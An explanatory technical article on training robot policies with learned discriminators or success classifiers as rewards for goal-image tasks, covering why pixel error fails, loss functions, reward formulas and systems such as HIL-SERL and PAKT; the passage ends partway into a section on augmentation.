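# Using a learned discriminator as the reward for robot tasks specified by images

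## Why pixel error is a poor measure of reaching a goal

In robot learning, a discriminator is a neural network that scores how closely a camera image resembles pictures of a finished task. When no sensor measures success, researchers train a discriminator and then train the robot to raise the score. The technique combines reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, with an idea from image generation. Researchers use it because the obvious alternative, comparing the camera image pixel by pixel with a picture of the goal, fails under ordinary conditions.

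Take a robot arm that has to push a mug across a table onto a coaster while a camera films the table. Several times a second the program controlling the arm receives an image and puts out an action, say a small movement of the gripper. That program is the *policy*, and it is usually a neural network. One recorded attempt at the task is a *rollout*. After each action the training software returns a number, the *reward*, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to maximise the total reward it can expect. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, write that total in the standard way:

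$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that weights early rewards more than late ones. The policy learns about the task only through $r$. If the software had the mug's position, $r$ could be minus the distance from the mug to the coaster.

In a simulator, the software can read the mug's coordinates, but on a real table somebody has to measure them. Lin and colleagues list methods that laboratories have used: motion sensors on door handles, motion-capture markers, scales under the objects, and a second robot arm that held the object so that its position could be calculated from the arm's. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) adds a thermal camera for pouring and motion capture for a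 pancake. Each of these serves one task. A rope or a cloth would need a sensor on every part of it, and sensors can hardly be used on food or loose grains at all. A painting is finished when the canvas looks right, so only a camera can be used to check it. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) points out that on cluttered tables the number and type of objects vary from scene to scene, so no fixed list of coordinates fits them all.

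A *goal image* specifies a task without instruments. Someone can put the mug on the coaster by hand, photograph the table, remove the mug, and use the photograph as the robot's goal. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues, 2019) calls this an appealing option because a user can often supply such a picture easily, but adds that it does not provide the reward. A function still has to turn the robot's current image and the goal image into a single number that serves as the reward.

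### Pixel error and the mug

The simplest such function is *pixel error*, the mean squared difference between the pixels of two images. Let $x$ be the camera image and $g$ the goal image, both in greyscale with $N$ pixels, each pixel a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Then

$$E(x, g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - g_i)^2$$

and the reward is $-E$, so that a perfect match earns zero and everything else earns less.

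Suppose the mug covers 2% of the image and differs from the table by 60 grey levels. Assume also that the coaster is the same grey as the table and the arm is out of view. When the mug stands clear of the coaster, 2% of the pixels show the mug in the goal image but bare table in the camera image, and another 2% show the reverse. The mean squared error is 0.04 × 60² = 144. On a later attempt, the arm pushes the mug exactly onto the coaster, but sunlight makes the whole image 15 levels brighter than the goal image. Every pixel is now off by 15, so the error is 15² = 225, which is higher than the error for the failed attempt. Any uniform brightness change of more than 12 levels, less than 5% of the scale, would also make the successful attempt score worse.

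A brighter room does not change how attempts rank if the brightness stays constant. A shift of 15 levels adds 225 to the error of every attempt, so the error for the misplaced mug would be 369 in the same sunlight. But if the light changes between attempts, it alters the reward by more than the mug can.

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) observe in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* that a small shift of an image can produce a large pixel error, although a person would barely notice it. Suppose a striped tablecloth fills the picture, its stripes alternating between two greys 20 levels apart. If the camera moves sideways by the width of one stripe, every pixel changes by 20 and the mean squared error rises to 400, even though the mug is still on its coaster. Yu and colleagues write that camera exposure and stray objects also cause this problem.

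A real camera will usually see the arm too. Suppose the arm covers 15% of the image at the same contrast as the mug. If the mug is on the coaster but the arm does not overlap its position in the goal image, the error is 0.30 × 3600 = 1080. If the arm matches the goal image but the mug is far from the coaster, the error is only 144. A policy can therefore get most of the available reward by copying the arm's pose without moving the mug.

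These cases all involve differences between images that don't matter to the task. Pixel error has another fault, which remains even when the light is steady, the camera is fixed and the arm is out of the picture. Suppose the mug slides towards the coaster, and let $f$ be the fraction of its target position that it already covers. The error is $144(1 - f)$. As long as $f$ is zero, the error is 144, whether the mug is just short of its target or at the far edge of the table. For a round mug seen from above, the positions at which it overlaps its target take up four times its own area, or 8% of the image, and the error is constant over the rest.

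*Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing* (Fischer and Ritschel, 2022) describes the same defect in computer graphics, where a program tries to recover an object's position from its picture. In the simplest example, the program moves a circle toward a target by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change reduces the error fastest. This works only if the circle overlaps its target from the start. Otherwise the gradient is zero and the circle stays where it is. In another example, the program must turn a mug until its handle points to the right. Once the handle is hidden behind the mug, no small rotation changes the image enough to lower the error. The paper's remedy is to average the renderings over many slightly different positions or angles, giving nearby ones more weight, so that a distant target still affects the gradient. This is harder for a robot, which would have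 to move the mug for each new image, while a program can just render the scene again.

Reinforcement learning does not need a gradient of the image, but the plateau is still a problem for it. It learns by comparing rollouts with different rewards, and here the reward is −144 at every step of every rollout until a random push moves the mug over part of its target.

### Where pixel error works

Pixel error does work in some settings, especially in simulation, where the camera and light stay fixed. In *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) used it as the planning cost for a simulated arm that pushes cubes, a cylinder and a sphere around a table. A video model predicts ten future frames for each candidate sequence of actions, and the planner gives preference to the sequences whose frames have the least pixel error against the goal image. With two video models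 trained with a plain pixel loss, the arm succeeded on 65% and 80% of the pushing tasks. The conditions were favourable because the goal images came from trajectories that the simulated robot had executed, so every goal was reachable. On a second set of tasks, which included pressing buttons and opening a drawer, Tian and colleagues got better plans by adding a classifier trained to recognise success at each task. This may be partly because pressing a button changes very few pixels.

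Xie and colleagues provide the most useful direct comparison. In a simulator, a gripper had to bring a rope of pearls into a given shape, and each of 30 test tasks came with five images of success. They trained policies on several rewards and measured how far the pearls ended up from their places in the goal shape, after moving the final and goal shapes to a common centre. One reward used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, and measured the distance between two images as the distance between their codes. Another, the oracle, used the true positions of the pearls.

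| Reward | Median distance from goal shape (lower is better) | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Learned classifier | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| Oracle | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

The learned classifier halved the median distance. Even so, Xie and colleagues call pixel distance a reasonably good measure for these tasks, which they attribute to clean simulated images with a fixed background. They do not expect this to hold in the real world, because pixel distance had already performed poorly in their own trials on a real robot with unfamiliar objects.

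Two details of the set-up matter when interpreting the results table. First, only the rope's shape counted, so the training images for a given shape showed ropes in different colours and positions, and pixel distance cannot disregard such variation. Second, the classifier had learned from 11,800 images, drawn largely from 360 other rope tasks, whereas pixel distance needs no training. The classifier was also vulnerable to reward exploitation, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task, and this accounted for most of its poor results.

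The gap is wider when the viewpoint moves. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues had a program walk through a simulated 3D room to a particular object, so the whole picture changed with every step. The policy trained on pixel distance reached the object in 33.0% of trials and the policy trained on the classifier in 77.8%, with a person judging the outcome.

Nair and colleagues trained a real robot arm to push a puck across a table, rewarding the policy for closeness to the goal in a learned representation. Over 15 test rollouts, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that used pixel error. The baseline policy also worked from raw images, which is a handicap, so pixel error can't explain the whole difference. In simulation they changed only the reward, and the policy still learned faster with the learned representation than with pixel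 error.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

Comparing images in a learned representation instead of by their pixels has become normal practice. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) says that current planning systems do this because large objects such as the robot arm dominate pixel error. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a typical version. An encoder network, trained beforehand on other images, divides the picture into 256 patches and describes each with 1,280 numbers. The cost is the mean squared difference between the numbers for the predicted image and those for the goal image, which is the formula for pixel error applied to features instead of pixels.

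Comparing image features instead of pixels can still give the robot too much weight relative to the object. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) tested this on nine simulated tasks that involve moving an object. It compared the effect of shifting only the robot's hand by 5 cm with that of leaving only the object off target by the margin that separates success from failure. On all nine tasks, and with every image distance in the comparison, shifting the hand produced the larger distance. Patches showing the robot filled about half the image but accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared feature distance. A simple linear readout of the same features could locate the object to well within the success margin, so the features contain the object's position, but a plain sum over all of them obscures it.

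*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* finds that straight-line distance in the latent representation fails to track closeness to the goal, even on a simple navigation task. A fixed formula doesn't account for which differences matter for the task, whatever its input, but a network can learn this from examples.

### The discriminator

The discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way of producing realistic images. Two networks train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image $x$, either a real one from the training data or one from the generator, and returns the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and his co-authors compare the generator to counterfeiters and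 the discriminator to the police: each side improves because the other does. In symbols,

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when $D$ gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is large when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the sum and adjusting $G$ to lower it. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that this is a game rather than an ordinary optimisation problem because each network's loss depends on both networks' parameters, but each network controls only its own. In theory, the game ends when the generated images match the real ones so well that $D$ returns ½ for every image.

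To tell real images from generated ones, a discriminator has to learn regularities that no pixel-by-pixel comparison captures. In an early use of this, Larsen and colleagues replaced the squared pixel error in an image-compressing network with the difference between a discriminator's internal representations of the original and reconstructed images. The network produced sharper faces, but some reconstructions also had noisy blue patterns, perhaps because the learned measure wrongly scored them as a perfect match.

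For the robot, the policy takes the generator's place. Pictures of the mug on the coaster serve as the real images, and pictures from the policy's rollouts serve as the generated ones. The discriminator learns to separate the two, and its output becomes the reward. If both sets include bright and dim light and many poses of the arm, then neither light nor pose helps to separate them, but the position of the mug does. This advantage over pixel error depends entirely on the pictures. If the goal images came from a sunny morning and the rollouts from a dull afternoon, the discriminator could separate them by brightness alone.

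The plateau is harder to get rid of. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for a fixed generator the best possible discriminator returns

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is the probability density of the image among the real ones and $p_g(x)$ its density among the generated ones. Early in training the arm has never put the mug on the coaster, so its images have practically no density among the goal pictures and $D^*$ is close to zero for all of them. A mug just short of the coaster and a mug at the far edge of the table again earn the same reward. Goodfellow and his co-authors ran into the equivalent problem with images, where an early discriminator could reject the generator's poor samples with such confidence that the generator had little gradient to learn from.

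## Collecting examples and training the discriminator

A discriminator for the mug task needs two sets of images. The *positives* show the mug on the coaster, and the *negatives* show it anywhere else. After collecting and labelling both sets, the researcher trains a network to separate them, tests it on images left out of training, and converts its output into a reward. Robotics papers often call such a network a success classifier, especially when it learns from labelled images before the policy starts training.

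### Collecting positives and negatives

Positives are goal images, and a discriminator usually needs hundreds of them. In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) worked with a four-fingered robot hand that had to turn objects in its palm. They collected 400 images of success for each task, with a person placing the object in the desired pose. A laboratory that already has recordings of people doing the task with the robot can take positives from those. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) uses the last few images of every demonstration.

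The positive examples should vary in everything that does not matter to the task, such as the arm's pose, because the discriminator can use any consistent difference between the positives and negatives to tell them apart. In *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021) trained a simulated humanoid robot to grab and lift a cube. They recorded images in ten sessions and changed the position of the robot's arm between sessions. Each session produced 200 images of success and 440 of failure.

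Negative examples, which show failures, are easy to produce but have to cover a wider range of situations than positive ones. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues trained a robot to push a mug onto a coaster. They warn that a policy can reach situations unlike any in the training images. The network's output there is unreliable and may be high. They write that preventing this would require negative examples from the whole range of possible situations, which nobody can collect in advance. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, therefore has an option to add images from the policy's own rollouts to the negative examples during training.

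*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL, in which a person can collect and label the examples in around five minutes. The operator steers the robot through the task with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper when pushed or twisted, and presses a button on the device once the task is complete. Cameras record throughout. Images marked by the button become positives and all others become negatives. About ten attempts of ten seconds each give the typical set of 200 positives and 1,000 negatives.

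In most of those 1,000 negatives the robot is far from finishing, so a network can reject them without learning what completion looks like. To reject *hard negatives*, failures that look much like success, it has to learn the difference. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, trained a robot to insert parts into electronic equipment and staged such failures, such as a part pushed only partway in, a part seated on one side only, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. They credit these images with reducing *false positives*, failures that the classifier scores as success. In the mug task, a hard negative would be a mug resting on the coaster's rim. Luo and colleagues record extra examples wherever the trained classifier makes mistakes. Singh and colleagues have the robot select the highest-scoring unlabelled image at regular intervals and ask a person whether it shows success.

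### What the network receives

The simplest discriminator takes the current camera image and returns one number, $D(x)$. Its weights encode what success looks like, so a new task needs a new network. Johannsmeier and Narang keep one classifier per task because a finished insertion looks very different from part to part.

Alternatively, the network can take both the current image $x$ and a goal image $g$ and return $D(x, g)$, its estimate of whether the two show the same outcome. It is trained on positive pairs, which show the mug at the same place on the table, perhaps with the arm in different poses, and negative pairs, which show the mug in two different places. After training on enough places, the network can score goals it wasn't trained on, so the user only has to supply a new photograph. This takes much more varied data, because the network has to learn which differences matter for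 tasks in general. If the mug always goes on the same fixed coaster, the single-image version is enough.

The classifier need not use the same camera views as the policy. In HIL-SERL's USB insertion task, the policy receives images from two wrist cameras and one side camera, but the classifier receives only the side view. Luo and colleagues crop every image to the area of interest before shrinking it to 128 by 128 pixels. Without the crop, shrinking a frame 1,280 pixels wide would remove nine-tenths of its horizontal resolution, which might hide the narrow gap that shows a part is not fully seated.

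### The two main losses

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it separates the two sets. The usual choice for a classifier is cross-entropy. Let $y_i$ be 1 if image $x_i$ is a positive and 0 if it is a negative. For $n$ images,

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \log D(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-D(x_i)\right)\right]$$

Only one of the two terms in the brackets counts for each image. It is $\log D(x_i)$ for a positive and $\log(1 - D(x_i))$ for a negative, so the loss is small when $D$ is close to 1 on positives and close to 0 on negatives. With natural logarithms, a positive scored at 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and one scored at 0.1 adds 2.30. The penalty has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can outweigh many correct answers. Apart from its sign, this is the objective that Goodfellow and colleagues gave their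 discriminator, with camera images in place of generated ones.

The network computes an unbounded score $f(x)$ and converts it to a probability, $D(x) = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. That probability depends on the ratio of positives to negatives in the training set. With 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, an image equally typical of both sets should get $D = 200/1200$, or about 0.17. Hu and colleagues avoid this dependence by filling each training batch with equal numbers of goal images and other images.

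The second loss belongs to the *Wasserstein discriminator*, which leaves out the squeezing step and uses the score $f$ directly:

$$L_{\text{W}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{rollouts}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{goals}}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\left(\lVert\nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x})\rVert_2 - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is the average score of the rollout images and the second is the average score of the goal images, so the network lowers the loss by pushing the two averages apart. These two terms alone have no minimum, because multiplying every score by ten would always lower the loss further. The third term, the *gradient penalty*, prevents this. The gradient $\nabla_{\hat{x}} f$ describes how the score responds to a small change in each pixel of $\hat{x}$, a blend of one goal image and one rollout image in random proportions. The gradient's length measures how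 steeply the score can change, and the penalty grows as that length departs from 1. The weight $\lambda$ is commonly 10. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) recount in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the penalty replaced an earlier method that clipped the network's weights, and later proved useful for ordinary discriminators too.

A Wasserstein discriminator can still give different scores to bad and worse images when a cross-entropy classifier scores them all near zero. But its gradient penalty limits how fast the score changes with pixel values, while the reward should depend on physical distance. With a single goal image, the function that best separates the average scores of goal and non-goal images, with a slope of at most 1, is minus the Euclidean distance between the pixels of $x$ and those of the goal image. This function ranks images exactly as pixel error does and has the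 same plateau. A trained network only approximates it, and varied goal images move the network further from it, so results in practice are usually better than the theory suggests, although the loss alone doesn't guarantee this.

### Testing on held-out images

Before its score is used as a reward, the network has to perform well on images it did not train on. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. Mouliets and colleagues split their data by recording session, using eight sessions for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing. Their classifiers averaged 98% accuracy on the test session, which the researchers attribute partly to the simple simulated scene.

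Accuracy alone can make a classifier look better than it is. With 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, a network that labels every image a failure is right on 83% of them. False positives need to be counted separately, because a policy collects a reward whenever the classifier wrongly reports success. Suppose a classifier mistakes 3% of failure images for successes and its errors are independent. In a failed attempt of 100 images, the chance of at least one false reward is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or 95%. Real errors are not independent and tend to cluster around near misses, so many failed attempts will contain none, but a policy can learn to return to the situations that produce them.

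### HIL-SERL and PAKT

HIL-SERL's classifier is small and quick to train. Luo and colleagues start with ResNet-10, a ten-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They add a two-layer head that uses the network's features to classify the image as a success or failure. They train with cross-entropy loss for 100 iterations, using the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0003. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the classifier predicts success and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for gripper movements in grasping tasks.

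The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and takes over whenever the policy needs correcting during training. After training, the policy succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of the twelve tasks below. The last column gives the success rate of policies trained by imitation. For most tasks, the imitation policies had the same number of training attempts and human corrections, but they learned instead from 50 demonstrations for the Jenga task and 200 for the flipping task.

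| Task | Classifier accuracy | Training time (hours) | Success by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory module | 97% | 1.5 | 29% |
| Mount solid-state drive | 95% | 1 | 79% |
| Pick up and plug in USB connector | 96% | 2.5 | 26% |
| Press cable into clip | 97% | 1.25 | 95% |
| IKEA shelf, first side panel | 97% | 2 | 77% |
| IKEA shelf, second side panel | 97% | 1.75 | 79% |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 95% | 1 | 35% |
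| Fit car dashboard | 98% | 2 | 41% |
| Hand object from arm to arm | 99% | 2.5 | 79% |
| Fit timing belt | 96% | 6 | 2% |
| Whip block out of Jenga tower | none (human judged) | 1.25 | 8% |
| Flip object in pan | 97% | 1 | 46% |

These results depended on human demonstrations and corrections as well as the classifier. Luo and colleagues repeated three of the tasks (the memory module, the dashboard and the flipping) without demonstrations or corrections, and the policy never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of the memory module trials, none of the dashboard trials and all of the flipping trials. A reward that stays at zero until the task is complete can't guide a policy that has never completed it, so people had to bring the policy close to the goal.

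Johannsmeier and Narang, at NVIDIA, followed the same recipe in 2026 with more data, about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. An image counts as a positive if the operator was holding down a button when the camera took it. Training leaves the ResNet-10 unchanged and adjusts only the layers added on top, with the same loss, optimiser, learning rate and number of iterations as in HIL-SERL. The policy receives a reward of 1 only when the classifier returns more than 0.85. This strict threshold reduces false positives but misses some successes. They freeze the classifier before training the policy, so the reward for a given image never changes during that training. This also means the classifier can't correct a false positive that the policy finds later, which makes the deliberate near misses more important.

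Johannsmeier and Narang compared the original HIL-SERL system with PAKT, which has a smoother motion controller and lets the operator guide the arm by hand. Success rose from 88% to 98% for the memory module and from 85% to 99% for a busbar, a metal strip that carries power. Both systems succeeded at least 99% of the time on the other two tasks. All versions followed the same classifier recipe, so these gains come from the controller and the teaching method. The 88% is a useful check on HIL-SERL, which had reached 100% on the memory module in its developers' laboratory. Johannsmeier and Narang averaged the 88% over five training runs, using their own robot and a modified slot. They ran each of the other tasks once, and used a single trained operator throughout.

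### Turning the output into a reward

HIL-SERL and PAKT reduce the discriminator's output to a yes or no. Other systems keep the whole range of $D$ and convert it to a reward with a formula. Singh and colleagues and *SERL* use $\log D$, while *Self-Improving Robots* uses $-\log(1-D)$. The difference $\log D - \log(1-D)$ recovers the raw score $f$ from which the network computed $D$.

| Reward | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.9$ |
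|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 1 if $D > 0.85$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All of these rewards increase with $D$, but they reward progress at different stages. If the policy raises $D$ from 0.001 to 0.01, $\log D$ grows by 2.30 and $-\log(1-D)$ by only 0.01. From 0.9 to 0.99, $\log D$ grows by 0.10 and $-\log(1-D)$ by 2.30. So $\log D$ gives more guidance when the policy is just starting to learn, and $-\log(1-D)$ gives more when it has almost finished.

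The sign of the reward also matters. Training software normally gives no reward after an attempt ends, so if every step earns a negative reward, the policy gets a higher total by ending the attempt early. Suppose $D$ is 0.1 until the mug reaches the coaster, and an attempt also ends when the mug falls off the table. With $\log D$ as the reward, 40 steps of careful pushing total 40 × −2.30 = −92, while knocking the mug to the floor in five steps totals only −11.5, so the policy learns to knock it off.

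Rewards that are always positive have the opposite effect. Suppose the arm holds the mug just short of the coaster, where $D$ is 0.5, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps. With a reward of $-\log(1-D)$, it collects 100 × 0.69 = 69 by staying there. If it pushes the mug onto the coaster at step 40, where $D$ is 0.9, the attempt ends with a total of 39 × 0.69 + 2.30, or about 29, which is less than half of what it gets by waiting.

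Kostrikov and colleagues show the same effect in imitation learning, where the discriminator compares the policy's moves with an expert's. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives $D = 1/2$ for the move from state 1 to state 2, which makes up half of both policies' moves. It gives $D = 2/3$ for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The looping policy earns 2.44, because it collects the reward for the first move twice and the step back carries no penalty.

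They also tested how much of a policy's success can come from the reward's sign alone. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose attempt ends when it falls, with an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for everything, so each step earned a reward of 0.69 whatever the robot did. Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than a policy trained by copying the expert's actions. A good result with a positive reward is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything, at least in tasks where success depends mostly on staying upright.

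Mouliets and colleagues ran into this problem because they gave the classifier's score as the reward at every step. One of their policies averaged a reward of 2.5 and lifted the cube in 80% of attempts. Another, which used the same learning algorithm but took its last 15 rewards as input instead of images, averaged 1.83 but succeeded in 97%. They noticed that policies collected less reward when they finished sooner, and concluded that success rate was the more reliable measure.

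The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to let the discriminator learn what ending is worth. After the last step $T$ of an attempt, the software moves the robot into an artificial *absorbing state* and keeps it there for ever. The input for this state has a marker set to 1 and zeros everywhere else. The total from the last step onwards is then

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}$$

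where $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for the last action and $r_{\text{abs}}$ is a learned reward, paid at every step in the absorbing state, that takes the place of zero. The expert's attempts also end in the absorbing state, so the discriminator no longer treats it as worthless. In the three-state example, the looping policy gets there two steps late and misses two payments. If $D$ is 0.5 in the absorbing state and the other rewards stay as they were, those payments are worth 1.35 after discounting, about twice the 0.66 that the loop had gained.

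In a simulation of a Kuka arm moving blocks, Kostrikov and colleagues found that a policy trained with $-\log(1-D)$ failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. Their full method, which includes the absorbing state, learned the tasks quickly. However, all endings lead to the same absorbing state, so an attempt that ends with the mug on the floor would earn the same reward afterwards as one that ends with the mug on the coaster. It is safer to end an attempt only on success or when time runs out, and to treat running out of time as an interruption that doesn't lead to the absorbing state.

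Changing the reward formula does not remove the problem. The difference $\log D - \log(1-D)$ can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator recognises the policy's attempts so easily that nearly all rewards are negative, and the policy again learns to stop early. The Wasserstein score has no natural zero, since adding 100 to every score leaves its loss unchanged, so the user has to choose one. The yes-or-no reward avoids this problem if it is given once, on completion, and ends the attempt. Discounting then favours faster success. With HIL-SERL's discount factor of 0.97 for the memory module, success after 25 steps is worth 0.47 at the start of the attempt, and success after 50 steps is worth only 0.22.

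### Keeping the reward from going flat

A discriminator that separates the two sets perfectly brings back the plateau, because $D$ is near 0 for every failure, and so is $-\log(1-D)$. *Self-Improving Robots* warns that the reward becomes sparse in this way when the classifier distinguishes goal images well from those the policy produces. Using $\log D$ helps less than it seems to. Its value can still differ between two failures when both probabilities are tiny, but cross-entropy penalizes high scores on all failures, with no term that makes the nearer one score higher. Singh and colleagues observe that log-probabilities often do rise smoothly as the robot approaches the goal. This happens because neural networks tend to give similar images similar scores, but prolonged training can remove the effect.

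*Mixup* counters this by training on blends of images. The software takes two images $x_a$ and $x_b$ with labels $y_a$ and $y_b$, draws a random weight $m$ between 0 and 1, and forms $\tilde{x} = m x_a + (1-m) x_b$. Hu and colleagues combine it with a gradient penalty in a single loss:

$$L = m\,\ell\left(D(\tilde{x}), y_a\right) + (1-m)\,\ell\left(D(\tilde{x}), y_b\right) + 10\left(\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert_2 - 1\right)^2$$

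Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy for one image. If $x_a$ is a success, $x_b$ a failure and $m$ is 0.7, the first two terms are smallest when $D$ returns 0.7. The network's output therefore has to rise gradually from 0 to 1 as the blend shifts from failure to success, whereas an ordinary classifier's output could jump. However, the blend shows two faint mugs, like a double exposure, rather than one mug 70% of the way to the coaster. Mixup makes the score smooth between images, but whether the score is also smooth along the mug's real path depends on how the network generalises.

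The gradient penalty reduces the same jump more directly. A classifier that returns 0.01 for one image and 0.99 for an almost identical one must have a very steep gradient between them, which the penalty discourages. Hu and colleagues found mixup and the penalty essential for stable training on images, and write that both also gave the policy a smoother reward. Their robot hand learned to turn a three-pronged object with an 80% success rate, without demonstrations of the turning itself. *Self-Improving Robots* combines mixup with random crops and shifts of the training images and with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can magnify input differences.

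A smaller network should also help more failures near the goal keep an intermediate score, because it has fewer weights with which to memorise individual images or draw an intricate boundary around the positives. Training only a small head on top of a fixed image network has a similar effect, as does stopping after 100 iterations. But size is a weaker control than a penalty, because even a tiny network can produce a steep jump in score if its weights grow large.

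Smoothing also weakens the effect of hard negatives. Training on an image of a memory module one millimetre short of its seat makes the classifier's output drop sharply right beside the goal, while mixup and the gradient penalty flatten that drop. HIL-SERL and PAKT can use a sharp classifier because demonstrations and corrections bring the policy to the goal. The robot hand had no such help with the turning, so it needed a reward that rose gradually toward the goal.

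## Making the score ignore lighting, viewing angle and rendering

A discriminator learns whatever difference best separates its two sets of training images, and that difference may have nothing to do with the task. Suppose someone photographs the mug on the coaster in the morning, when each image has an average brightness of 140 grey levels, and the robot does all its rollouts in the evening, when each image averages 100. A network that only checks whether the average exceeds 120 classifies every image correctly. A policy trained in the evening then gets the same low reward wherever it pushes the mug. Testing on held-out images doesn't reveal the fault if the successes were also photographed in the morning and the failures in the evening.

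Lighting, viewing angle and rendering style are *irrelevant variation*, meaning differences between images that do not bear on whether the task is done. If the discriminator keeps training on new rollouts, it relies more on these differences as the policy improves, as Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. At first, both the mug's position and the brightness distinguish the goal images from the rollouts. Once the policy puts the mug on the coaster, only the brightness does. Unlike an image generator, the robot cannot learn to remove this difference by making its images brighter.

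Żołna and colleagues showed that this happens even when the lighting, camera and robot are the same in both sets. Their simulated arm had to lift a red block, and the positives were frames from 100 human demonstrations. Standard adversarial training worked until they added a blue and a green block to the table. The discriminator then memorised where the extra blocks stood in the demonstrations. It scored frames from those demonstrations near 1 but frames from 25 further demonstrations below 0.5, as if they came from the policy. The policy did much better when its attempts started with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations, because the positions no longer identified the demonstrations. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that a policy trained on irrelevant cues can settle into states that correspond to no meaningful behaviour.

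### Pairs of images

A discriminator that compares the camera image with a goal image has the same fault if its positive pairs are two copies of one photograph. Only the positive pairs are then identical, so the network can reach perfect accuracy by checking whether the pixel error is zero. Sensor noise alone makes any new camera image differ from the goal image, so this network would reject every success. A network whose score fell gradually as pixel error rose would still score the failure in the mug example above the sunlit success, because their errors were 144 and 225.

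Pairing different photographs of the same finished state can teach the network to ignore lighting and viewing angle. If a mug on a coaster is photographed under four lights and from three cameras, the 12 photographs make 66 positive pairs. The negative pairs need the same mixture of lights and cameras. If they always shared one light and one camera, the network could learn that a change of lighting means success. The two photographs in a pair should have the same light equally often in positive and negative pairs, and the same applies to cameras. Taking two photographs in each setting, with the arm in a different pose, also provides positive pairs in which both the light and the camera match.

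In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) apply the same rule to pairs of videos and never pair a video with itself.

### Varied data and augmentation

For a single-image discriminator, the equivalent is to collect successes and failures under the same range of conditions. In the example, the researcher would also photograph the finished task in the evening and record some rollouts in the morning. Where this is impractical, the researcher can use *augmentation*, which randomly changes the images during training.

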